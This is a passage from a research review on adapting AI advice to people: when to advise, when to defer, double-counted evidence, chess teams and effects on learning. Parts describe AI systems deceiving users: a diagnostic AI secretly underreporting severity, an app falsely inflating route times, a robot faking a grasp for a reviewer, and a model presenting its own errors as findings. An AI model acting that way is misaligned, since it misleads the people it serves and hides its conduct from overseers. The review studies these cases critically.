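Giacchetta and colleagues ran two studies with a total of 545 participants. Each person classified 20 emails or 20 blurred images and could see a prediction for up to 6 or up to 14 of them. In half the conditions the policy decided when to show the prediction, and in the other half people asked for it. On images, people were right 80% of the time with the policy and 77% when they decided when to ask. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, too close to tell apart.

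The participants' freedom to refuse advice may explain the difference between the tasks. People who had asked for help with an email followed the advice 96% of the time, while those who received it without asking followed it 85% of the time. If people in the policy's group had followed every prediction they saw, they would have got 85% of the emails right. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, but the explanation fits the models of partial compliance, in which the benefit of advice depends on how likely people are to take it.

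Other work on timing has measured whether help came at the right moment. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), where people predicted defendants' risk, a learned policy correctly chose whether to give advice 74% of the time, compared with 42% for a system that always advised. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a system with a well-matched model of its user missed 21% of the moments when people needed help. With a mismatched model it missed 44%, about the same as with random timing. These figures suggest that a model of the person is useful for timing, and that the wrong model can be as bad as none. They don't measure how much people's final decisions improved.

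Withholding advice on some decisions also affects how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised some participants every time. For others, it withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions and explained that it advised selectively. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice from the selective adviser, apparently because they found it less tiring, while people who considered themselves inexperienced tended to accept less. A designer who decides when the AI should advise based on the average user could therefore make advice less effective for the people who need it most.

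### Agreeing with confident people

An AI is most useful where people's judgement is weak, but they may stop listening if it often contradicts them when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proposes switching between two models. One learns to agree with people when they are confident, and the other learns to be right when they are unsure. The system shows the more confident model's answer.

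The proposal rests on a particular human model. A person who is confident follows her own judgement. If she is unsure, she follows the AI with probability

$$r = 1 - d,$$

where $d$ is the share of her confident cases in which the AI disagrees with her.

Suppose she answers 100 questions. On 50 she is confident and right 90% of the time. On the other 50 she is unsure and right half the time, while the AI is right 90% of the time. If the AI contradicts her on 20% of the confident questions, she follows it on 80% of the unsure ones and gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of them right. If the AI always agrees with her when she is confident, she follows it on all of the unsure questions and gets 90% of them right, which is four more out of 50.

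Amin and colleagues tested their system on photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. People are usually sure about the objects and often confused about the breeds. No one used the AI in this test. Instead, the researchers used the formula to simulate what a team would decide, based on people's error patterns and levels of agreement in 4,644 earlier answers. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

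| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agrees with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complements unsure people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switches between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching system produced the best team, but it was also by far the most accurate AI on its own. Its two networks specialised in different images, and the researchers stopped training early so that people would still have something to contribute. A single network with more training might have been just as accurate. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 6-point gain over the standard AI came from agreeing with people at the right times. The simulated team was also less accurate than the switching system would have been alone.

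The row for the single model trained for team accuracy is clearer evidence for adaptation. Although that model was less accurate than the standard AI, it made a slightly better team. But this result also depends on the formula describing people accurately.

The formula assumes that a confident person would never have accepted a correction, so it counts no loss from agreeing with her mistakes. In the example, she is confident and wrong on five questions. An AI that persuaded her to fix those five, without talking her out of any right answers, would gain more than the four that agreement brings. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) gives some evidence from real people. Participants ranked items for survival, received advice from an AI assistant and then gave a final ranking. The more wrong items someone had included at first, the more wrong items the assistant tended to recommend.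 Participants whose own errors were repeated in the advice did worse in the end, while overall overlap between their ranking and the advice made no significant difference. That assistant wasn't choosing strategically when to agree, so the study doesn't refute the switching system, but it shows that agreement can worsen results if people are still open to correction.

### What the comparisons support

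The studies adapt different things, and few of them compare the adaptive method with good advice that isn't adaptive.

| Study | What adapts, and to whom | Could people refuse? | Comparison with good non-adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Narayanan and colleagues | The move, to players of a given rating | No | Stockfish's move |
| Wildfire, Straitouri and colleagues | The number of options, to the average player | No | The AI playing alone, but no optional advice |
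| Kitchen, Bastani and colleagues | The subject of the tip, to common mistakes | Yes | Tips from other sources, none based on how people continue |
| Emails and images, Giacchetta and colleagues | The timing of help, to the average person | Yes | People choosing when to see the same help |
| Photographs, Amin and colleagues | The choice of model, to people's confidence | Only in simulation | A standard AI of lower accuracy |

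Of these, only the chess trial tested with real people whether an assistant should plan for the person's own next moves or for perfect ones. The Minecraft study didn't make a similar comparison, because its participants never tried an assistant that had trained with near-optimal simulated people. Older experiments by Elmalech and colleagues found that slightly wrong advice can work better than the right answer, but the difficulty there was getting people to accept the advice, while in chess it was continuing the game after following the advice.

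The evidence for adapting the content of advice is therefore strongest for weaker players who get help once, when the best move leads to a situation they can't handle. The advantage shrinks as people become more skilled or the assistant steps in more often. The kitchen experiment also shows that people can learn to handle a difficult recommendation if they have several attempts and the recommendation addresses what is really holding them back. In that case, an assistant that steers them towards something easier could leave them with a worse result than they could have achieved.

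The size of the benefit also depends on which positions the assistant helps with. At a rating of 800, Valuemax's simulated lead over Stockfish was only about 2 points in random positions, but in the trial the weakest group gained more than 35 points in positions picked for a large predicted gain. An assistant that can recognise such positions could help only in those. For players above 2000, using the model to choose positions brought no measurable advantage, so a designer would need to check its predictions against real results before relying on them.

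## When does the person on the spot know more than the learned policy?

In the chess trial, nobody doubted that the engine could find the best move, and the question was whether players could follow it up. Outside games, the person sometimes has better grounds for a decision than a policy learned from past records. For example, the Nottingham driver is right to ignore the routing app and go through the open gate, and allowing for her mistakes would not improve the app's advice.

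A person can know more than a learned policy for two reasons. She may know a fact about the case that nobody recorded, or the records may contain every relevant fact but too few cases for the policy to learn from. Collecting more records of the same kind solves only the second problem.

### A fact that nobody recorded

Suppose an illness has two treatments, and which one works depends on a sign that doctors can see at the bedside but the hospital's records leave out.

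| Patients | Share of all patients | Success with treatment A | Success with treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sign | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| With the sign | 30% | 10% | 90% |

A policy without access to the sign has to treat these patients alike. Giving everyone A succeeds in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases, and giving everyone B succeeds in 34%, so the best such policy gives everyone A. More records would make the 66% estimate more precise but wouldn't raise the success rate.

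A clinician who reads the sign correctly with probability $q$ and treats accordingly succeeds with probability

$$0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8\,q.$$

Her success rate exceeds the policy's 66% when $q$, the probability that she reads the sign correctly, is above 70%. If she is right about the sign 80% of the time, she succeeds in 74% of cases, and if she never misreads it, in 90%. Her accuracy has to exceed 70% because someone who always assumed the sign was absent would be right that often. At 65% accuracy, only 44% of the patients who seem to have the sign actually have it, so she should still give them A. If she acts on her own reading instead, her success rate drops to 62%, below the policy's.

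The hospital's records can also mislead. If its clinicians always read the sign correctly, they give each treatment only to patients it suits, and the records show a 90% success rate for both. A policy learned from those records might give everyone B, with a predicted success rate of 90%, and succeed only 34% of the time. In this example, the records become more misleading as the clinicians get better at using the sign. Statisticians call an unrecorded fact that affects both the choice and the outcome an *unobserved confounder*.

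The Nottingham gate was easier to learn about because it was open to every driver and eventually showed up in their recorded trips. The bedside sign differs from patient to patient, so someone has to start recording it, because past choices can't show whether the next patient has it.

### Too few cases

Now suppose that the records are complete, and that A really succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. The hospital has tried each on ten patients, and its policy picks whichever has done better so far, tossing a coin if they are level. B is ahead 25% of the time and level 16% of the time, so the policy picks the wrong treatment in 25% + 8% = 33% of such hospitals. After 200 patients on each treatment, the gap between the observed success rates has a standard deviation of

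$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.05.$$

After 200 patients on each treatment, the true gap of 0.1 between the treatments is about two standard deviations of the estimated gap, so the learned policy picks the worse treatment only about 2% of the time. A doctor who picks the better treatment 80% of the time is less accurate than that policy, but more accurate than one learned from ten patients on each. The doctor and the policy are equally accurate at about 35 patients on each.

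Large databases can have the same problem. If a hospital has 20,000 records and describes each patient by ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,024 possible types of patient. If the patients were spread evenly, there would be about 20 of each type, or ten per treatment.

The doctor's choices succeed 58% of the time on average and the ten-patient policy's choices 56.7%, a small gap compared with the 24 percentage points that knowing the bedside sign could add. If the true rates were 90% and 10%, a policy based on ten patients per treatment would almost never choose the worse one. Having too few cases mostly leads to wrong choices between options that are nearly as good as each other, where a wrong choice does the least harm. Rare disasters are an exception, since a side effect that kills one patient in a hundred has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten patients.

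A doctor also needs some basis for her 80%, because she may have seen no more patients of this type than the hospital has recorded. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) reviews research on when to trust people's intuition. Intuition can beat statistical rules when data are scarce or unrepresentative, but only if the person has had long practice in a stable environment with reliable feedback. Our doctor could draw on what she knows about similar illnesses and how the treatments work. A large AI model can also draw on related knowledge, so people may not keep this advantage.

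### Deciding which cases to hand over

*Deferral* means handing a decision to the person instead of letting the learned policy make it. In the off-switch example, the robot compared its own error rate with the person's for a single action. A deferral system has to make a similar comparison for each new case.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, designed one that learns from records of people's past decisions. Such records show only what followed from the action someone took. A shop knows that a customer bought at one price, but not whether she would have paid more. The system learns a policy $\pi$ for choosing actions, and a router $d$ that gives the probability of sending a case to a person. It picks both to maximise

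$$\sum_i \left[\, d(x_i)\,\big(r_i - C(x_i)\big) + \big(1-d(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\; r_i \right].$$

For case $i$, $x_i$ is the recorded facts, $a_i$ is the action the person took and $r_i$ is the resulting reward. $C$ is the cost of the person's time. The first part is the reward people got, minus $C$. The second part estimates the reward the policy would have got, dividing by $\hat\pi_0$, the estimated probability that people take that action in such cases. Suppose doctors gave B to 20 out of 100 similar patients, and 15 of the 20 recovered. Each recovery counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the estimate is 75 recoveries if all 100 patients were given B.

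Designers can train the policy first and the router afterwards, or train both together. Joint training lets a simple policy focus on the cases that people won't handle, whereas a policy trained alone has to compromise across all cases.

The method assumes that people have sometimes tried every action in each type of case. When they have never tried an action, Gao and colleagues suggest treating it as a bad one. For example, an airline's agents may never offer a passenger twice the fare for a short delay, probably for good reason. The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, but they omit the bedside sign. With perfect clinicians, the formula estimates 90% success for both the clinicians and a policy of always giving A. If the clinicians' time costs anything, the system replaces them with that policy, and actual success falls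 to 66%.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on sentences from biomedical journals that five people had labelled as scientific or not. The reward was 1 for a correct label, with a penalty for each human decision. These are average total rewards on the test sentences.

| Charge per human decision | People alone | Policy alone | Policy and router trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 |
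| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 |

The charges imply a test set of about 300 sentences, which leaves about 700 for training. The table therefore also compares people directly with a policy trained on a small dataset. People labelled 83% of the sentences correctly and the policy 77%. Both worked from the same text, so people did better because they read it better, not because they had private facts. The policy was a small neural network, and a current language model would bring far more knowledge of English to the task.

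With no charge, the team only matched people working alone. Its gains at charges of 0.05 and 0.1 came from saving people's time, and the lead at 0.05 is small enough to be due to chance. The team also earned more at 0.1 than at 0.05. Training evidently missed a better way to divide the work at 0.05, since sending people the same sentences as at 0.1 would have incurred a smaller total charge.

When the researchers trained the router after the policy, the team earned 231.5 with no charge, though sending every sentence to people would have earned 250.3. The router may have overestimated how well the policy performed because it evaluated the policy on the same records used to train it. If so, a shortage of cases weakens the policy and also makes it harder for the router to detect that weakness and hand over to people.

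### When people act on facts missing from the records

Loan officers may visit an applicant, and doctors may ask about a patient's habits, without writing down what they learn. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, allow for this by setting a limit, $\Gamma$, on how far unrecorded facts can shift the odds of a person's choice. Suppose doctors treat half of the patients with a certain record, so the odds of treatment are 1:1. With $\Gamma = 4$, the odds for a particular patient can be anywhere between 1:4 and 4:1, or a probability between 20% and 80%.

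If the records suggest that a case should count with weight $\tilde W$, which is 1 divided by the estimated probability of the action, the true weight $W$ lies in the range

$$1 + \frac{\tilde W - 1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; W \;\le\; 1 + \Gamma\,(\tilde W - 1).$$

In this example $\tilde W = 2$, so the true weight is between 1.25 and 5. The system chooses the policy and router that do best under the least favourable weights in the range.

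Gao and Yin illustrate this with a toy example, restated here in terms of patients. Half the patients have a hidden condition. Treating a patient who has it is worth 2, not treating a patient who doesn't is worth 1, and a wrong choice is worth 0. Doctors choose correctly 80% of the time, so their decisions are worth an average of 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per patient. Treating everyone would average 1.

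An ordinary method would wrongly replace the doctors. Successful treatments make up 40% of the records, and with a weight of 2, the method estimates that treating everyone would earn 0.4 × 2 × 2 = 1.6. The cautious system uses the lowest permitted weight, 1.25, and gets 0.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 1. Because this is below 1.2, it leaves the decision to the doctors.

Gao and Yin prove that the best router sends a case to people whenever their expected result, after subtracting the cost of their time, beats the policy's. People who use hidden facts well can therefore outperform even the best policy based on recorded facts. But the method doesn't assume that hidden facts improve decisions. A doctor may prescribe according to how insistent a patient is, which the records don't show, without helping her patients. The system can calculate people's average results directly from the records, so it discounts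 only its estimate of the policy's results. If designers set $\Gamma$ too high, the system will discount that estimate too much and keep people in charge even where the policy is better. Designers have to choose $\Gamma$ from knowledge of the field or estimate it indirectly.

In the experiments, the cautious team did best when $\Gamma$ was close to its true value. In one simulation, the team beat people across a range of $\Gamma$ values, while a cautious policy working alone almost never did. Tests based on real loan applications and a real stroke trial gave similar results, and even when $\Gamma$ was too high, the team did better than a policy of never treating anyone.

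But the researchers simulated the doctors and loan officers. The hidden fact in the simulation was which option would turn out better for that person, which is the most useful thing anyone could know. In a further test with the real sentence labels, they created the confounding themselves by deleting selected records. The results show that the method can use hidden knowledge when people have it, but not how often professionals have it.

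Both methods also need records of people's decisions in conditions like those the system will face. Gao and colleagues suggest sending unfamiliar cases to people, citing earlier work in which people beat algorithms at pricing quotes with unusual features. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies software that has mastered its training tasks and then moves to a changed environment. At each step, the software must decide whether to act or let an expert it has never worked with take over.

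Danesh and colleagues chose a deferral rule without seeing the new environment by training a deliberately weak copy of the software and having the normal version act as the expert. They compared 23 ways of producing such rules in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a rule trained directly on the test conditions. The experts were programs trained for the new environment, so the researchers assumed that they would choose better actions there and tested only whether the software could detect when it needed their help.

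### Advice that repeats what the person already knows

Deferral gives each decision to either the person or the policy. Many systems instead show their recommendation to a person who makes the final decision, and the result then depends on how well she combines it with her own knowledge. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of such advice into two parts:

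$$\text{benefit} = \text{value of the new information} - \text{cost of misusing it}.$$

In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Considered alone, a flag from either one means the patient has a 6.5% probability of disease. If both flag the patient, and they used separate evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%.

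Now suppose that both flags come from the same X-ray and the AI adds nothing to the doctor's reading. The probability is still 6.5% after the second flag, but a doctor who treats that flag as independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83.1%. Economists call this double counting of evidence *correlation neglect*, and it can make accurate advice harmful.

The framework imagines a pool of small clues, with the person and the AI each seeing some of them. The *overlap coefficient* $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses six clues and the doctor has seen four of them, $\lambda$ is 4/6, or about 67%. The strength of each party's information, $\tau$, grows with the number of clues. With $\tau_0$ for what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ for the person and $\tau_A$ for the AI, the expected squared error of a person who neglects the overlap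 is

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\,\tau_A}{T^2}, \quad \text{where } T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A.$$

The first term is what her error would be if all the AI's clues were new to her, and the second is the error that overlap adds. Without advice her error is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the AI's own is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. The best arrangement for each level of overlap is the one with the smallest of these three errors. In the table, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1, so an AI of strength 1 is as well informed as the person.

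| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | AI strength up to 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 67% | AI strength below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
| 85% | AI strength below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Advice from a weak AI helps when its overlap with what the person already knows is below one half, because most of what it contributes is new. Above one half, the person's double counting of shared information does more harm than the new information does good. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with advice than without it, so the harm comes entirely from failing to do so.

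Amin, Bennouna and colleagues conclude that, unless people learn to use advice better, AI working alone must eventually outperform a person with AI advice as the AI improves. But in their model, the AI can use only clues it has access to. Suppose the overlap is 25% and all the clues the AI could ever access add up to a strength of 2. The AI then never reaches the 2.6 it would need to overtake the person with advice, however well it uses its data. Unrecorded facts like the bedside sign can keep the person ahead in this way.

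They also show that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI draws more clues from the same pool, but changes when the AI gains a new source, such as another sensor. They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap. An interface could also separate new evidence from what the doctor has already considered. The framework is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured $\lambda$ in a hospital, so the thresholds are illustrations rather than targets.

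### What people add in practice

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In decision tasks, it also tended to do worse than the better of the two. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how people compare with current models, but the pattern is consistent with people being unable to tell when to defer to the AI.

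Field evidence is similarly mixed. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues cite gains from AI assistance in medical imaging and call centres. They also cite a 2023 study in which radiologists sometimes made worse diagnoses after seeing AI predictions, because they combined the predictions badly with their own information.

Weaker decision-makers can still have useful information. Saghafian and Idan describe research with the Mayo Clinic, in which Saghafian took part, on transplant patients at risk of returning to hospital. An algorithm clearly beat the best human expert, but a model that combined the algorithm with experts' intuition beat both. The combined model limited how much intuition could change its predictions, so the result is better evidence for collecting experts' judgements than for letting experts overrule the algorithm.

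Overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If a doctor rejects the recommended drug and the patient recovers, the patient might have recovered on that drug too. Comparing her overrides with cases where she accepted the recommendation doesn't help much, since she overrides in unusual cases. When the doctor and the system disagree and either treatment is acceptable, a hospital could learn more by choosing between the two at random.

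### Chess teams

Researchers can replay a chess position as often as they like to see where each choice leads. Between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and chess programs, known as centaurs, consistently won tournaments open to people, programs and mixed teams, although programs were already stronger than any human. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated such teams with two neural networks: Maia, which had learned to imitate human players, and Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a manager chose between them. The scores below count a win as 1 and a draw as a half, across 1,000 games between a team of nearly equal players and a chess engine.

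| Who chose between the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody: Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Nobody: Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine, best setting | 0.50 |
| A manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that played out both moves | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself, at a setting close to the one where it managed best. It was a worse manager than its strength suggests because it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but the team had to play on. The trained manager saw the board but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which positions suited which player.

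Good management became harder as the teams became more unequal. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and paired it with three stronger versions of Leela. Both managers improved on Leela alone in the least unequal team, but neither did in the other two. In those two, the oracle still achieved large gains by usually choosing Leela's move and picking Maia's in a few important positions.

The oracle's score overstates how much Maia could contribute, because the oracle could simulate the actual opponent's replies before choosing between moves. With that foresight, it could outperform two equally weak players by picking whichever move would turn out better, even if neither player knew anything the other didn't. The trained manager's results are a better guide. They show that a human-like player can add something to a partner of similar strength, but its contributions are too rare to find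 with these methods when the partner is much stronger.

Deferral is also hard to reduce to a rule that people could follow. The researchers described each position by features players would recognise, such as the number of pieces and how freely the king could move. No single feature explained much of the trained manager's choices. A simple weighted sum of the features always chose the same player, although a large neural network used them with some success.

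The chess teams included no real people, and both players saw the whole board. This setup can therefore test differences in skill, but not what a person gains from knowing a fact that was never recorded.

### Missing knowledge or missing skill?

The strongest AI models of 2026 also fall short of people in some office work. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades them by the standards it sets for employees. In November 2026, Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The models might have lacked skill, or they might have lacked the employees' knowledge of the organisation's habits, readers and earlier projects.

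The 17-point gap between the two models points to a difference in skill. Both faced the same tasks and standards, so the gap can't come from facts about Epoch AI that only its employees know. An earlier round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), provides more detailed examples. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Fable 5.1 many samples of the organisation's graphic style, so it had the relevant local knowledge, but it failed to apply the pattern and produced a cluttered chart.

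In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Any careful researcher could have caught that mistake, even without having worked at Epoch AI.

The remaining gap is harder to explain. In November, the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, which may depend partly on knowing what Epoch AI and its readers care about. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee. Like the models, a contractor lacks an employee's familiarity with the organisation, but an employee may simply be better at the work. Epoch AI could separate these explanations by giving experienced outsiders the same instructions and files. If they also scored only about 82%, the models would mainly be missing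 local knowledge, and Epoch AI could address this by writing more of it down.

A better model can close a skill gap. Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias is a poor judge of when to defer to a person, even when it can see the person's better answer.

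## What does adaptation do to people over time?

An app that plans around the nervous driver's mistakes keeps her on the back streets, where she never practises the left turn. Suppose she could learn it by taking the avenue 20 times. Those trips would average 20.5 minutes, compared with 15 on the back streets, so she would spend an extra 110 minutes learning. If she then made the turn nine times in ten, the avenue would average 11.4 minutes and save her 3.6 minutes a trip, making up the lost time after 31 more trips. An app will always choose the back streets if it scores each trip separately, or if it plans a year ahead but assumes that her driving will never improve.

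Over time, an assistant may also learn to work around her without telling her, or change what she believes and wants.

### Working around a partner

Designers often personalise AI systems because users have different values. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, argue that this creates a problem when the system's reward comes from an outside measure of how well the person and the AI perform together. The system will then learn to *compensate*, changing its own behaviour to offset the person's.

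In one example, a doctor works with a diagnostic AI that earns reward when the two of them diagnose patients accurately. The doctor also wants to perform interesting surgery, so she judges patients to be sicker than they are. Suppose she adds 2 points to every severity score the AI gives her, on a scale of 10, and operates at 7 or above. If the AI truthfully reports a 5, she operates on a patient who doesn't need it. If it reports a 3 instead, she arrives at 5, the correct score, and doesn't operate. The AI can learn to underreport severity without any concept of deception, because low reports earn more reward.

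The argument depends on one inequality. Let $a$ be the report that would be best with an ideal doctor, and $h'$ the way this doctor really behaves. The AI will learn to compensate if some other report $a'$ satisfies

$$R(s, h', a') > R(s, h', a),$$

where $s$ is the patient's condition and $R$ is the reward for an accurate diagnosis. An AI that learned the doctor's own goal perfectly and adopted it would have no reason to compensate, but it would then help her to perform needless operations. Swaminathan and Danks also doubt that an AI could learn her goal so precisely.

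The examples given to support the argument are AI systems that misled people. One system hovered a robot hand in front of a ball so that a reviewer would think the hand had grasped it, and another lied to its allies in the strategy game Diplomacy. Neither system was compensating for a partner's different values, so the examples show that AI systems can learn to deceive, but not that they compensate in the predicted way.

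The inequality also assumes the doctor's behaviour is fixed, but she may react. If she notices that she is operating less than she would like, she may start adding 4 points, and the AI will learn to subtract 4. If she discovers what the AI is doing, she may stop trusting it altogether. Patients are also at risk if she stops adding points, because the AI will report a patient who needs surgery as a 5 until it has learned about the change.

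The AI would learn the same behaviour if the doctor overrated severity because she misread scans. She would then want an accurate diagnosis as much as the patient does, so the AI could tell her about the pattern and she would probably welcome the correction. A doctor who wants to operate could use the same information to cancel out the AI's compensation. A reward for accuracy leads the AI to compensate in both cases, even though this serves the first doctor's goal and overrides the second's.

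Overriding someone's goal is not always wrong. Swaminathan and Danks consider it permissible, even if hidden, when five conditions hold:

- There is good evidence that the person's values harm someone.
- A reasonable person in the position of whoever is harmed would consent to the compensation.
- The team's goal is achievable and matters much more morally than the person's own.
- The AI compensates no more than necessary.
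- The AI actively limits any side effects.

The surgery case could meet these conditions, but a similar case with the driver would not. Suppose she can make the left turn but dislikes it as much as 15 minutes of driving, so taking the avenue, a 10-minute drive, is as bad for her as 25 minutes of driving. An app rewarded for short trips could falsely list the 15-minute back-street route as taking 26 minutes. She would then choose the avenue and arrive 5 minutes sooner, but by her own values she would be 10 minutes worse off, and nobody else would benefit. This deception differs from ordinary adaptation, in which the app would recommend a route that suits her.

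### Accuracy now or learning for later

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an assistant could aim to improve people's learning instead of their immediate results. Participants read about a fictional person, such as a physically inactive cook who wants to become more flexible, and chose the better of two sets of exercises for that person. For each question, the system could show an AI recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request or give no help.

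The researchers recorded how 142 people responded to these kinds of help, and used the data to train policies with the reward

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, d.$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and $d$ is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without help. One policy counted only immediate accuracy ($\lambda = 0$), and another counted only learning ($\lambda = 1$). The policies also depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*.

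In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people who had the accuracy policy answered significantly more questions correctly than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned significantly more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but people high in need for cognition did not. In the second, larger experiment, neither group learned significantly more with the learning policy.

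The accuracy result has a serious weakness because the system had information about whether each AI recommendation was right. The accuracy policy tended to show right recommendations and withhold wrong ones, which no real assistant could do as reliably. Since there were only two options, the system could also have replaced each wrong recommendation with the other option. The weak result for learning better indicates what such a system can do, but it is also limited because participants took the final test in the same session. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the data contained too weak a signal about learning and that none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much.

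### Better play that didn't last

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, tested people on endgame puzzles from Othello, a game in which two players compete to hold most of a board's 64 squares. One group of 111 people solved a puzzle with a chatbot and then two similar puzzles alone. Another 100 people solved all three alone. The researchers gave the chatbot the best next move and told it to act as a coach, but allowed it to reveal the move if someone asked.

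On the first puzzle, people with the chatbot finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for people without it. On the later puzzles, the chatbot group held only 0.25 more, which is not a reliable difference (95% confidence interval 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more). Any lasting effect of the chatbot, good or bad, was therefore small compared with the 5.7 discs it added while people had it.

How people used the chatbot mattered more. The table shows correlations between what participants wrote to the chatbot and their scores, on a scale from −1 to 1.

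| What the participant did more often | Score with the chatbot | Later score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the next move | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| Explained their own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |

One participant first asked the chatbot "where?!" and then wrote "now?" four times. That player won the assisted game with 33 discs but averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles and lost the assisted game with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study, yet rated the chatbot as unhelpful. An assistant that learned from its users' immediate scores or ratings would become more like the one the first player had.

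These correlations don't prove that explaining one's thinking improves later play. People who think carefully about the board may both explain more and learn more. The correlation remained when Li and colleagues adjusted for how skilled people were before they had the chatbot. But their measures of skill barely predicted how well people played, even in the group without a chatbot. The researchers did show, by rewriting participants' real messages and comparing the chatbot's replies, that asking directly for a move causes the chatbot to answer more directly.

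### When people outgrow the help

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require people to oversee high-stakes AI systems, on the assumption that the overseers will catch errors. Buçinca told Harvard's engineering school that badly designed assistance can undermine such oversight. Google DeepMind researchers studied an oversight task in which people check whether AI-written sentences are factually accurate.

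Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker that was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. People did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers gave those to people and tried nine ways of assisting them. Only one significantly improved their accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed them the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Most versions that included the verdict led people to accept it too often when it was wrong.

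The researchers later tested people from the same pool again. By then, people working alone judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing people the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

Jain and colleagues attribute the rise from 75.1% to 82.7% to practice. Weaker participants may also have dropped out between the tests, and the study can't show whether the earlier assistance taught people anything. Whatever the cause, a designer who had fitted the assistance to the first group would have given the second group help it didn't need. An adaptive assistant therefore has to withhold help from time to time to check how well people do without it.

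### A coach that earns reward for independence

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, make unaided performance the AI's objective. Their AI coach teaches people to fly a racing drone in a simulator by mixing its own steering commands with the learner's. In principle, its reward at each moment is

$$r^{C} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; \text{the learner flies alone from now on}\right],$$

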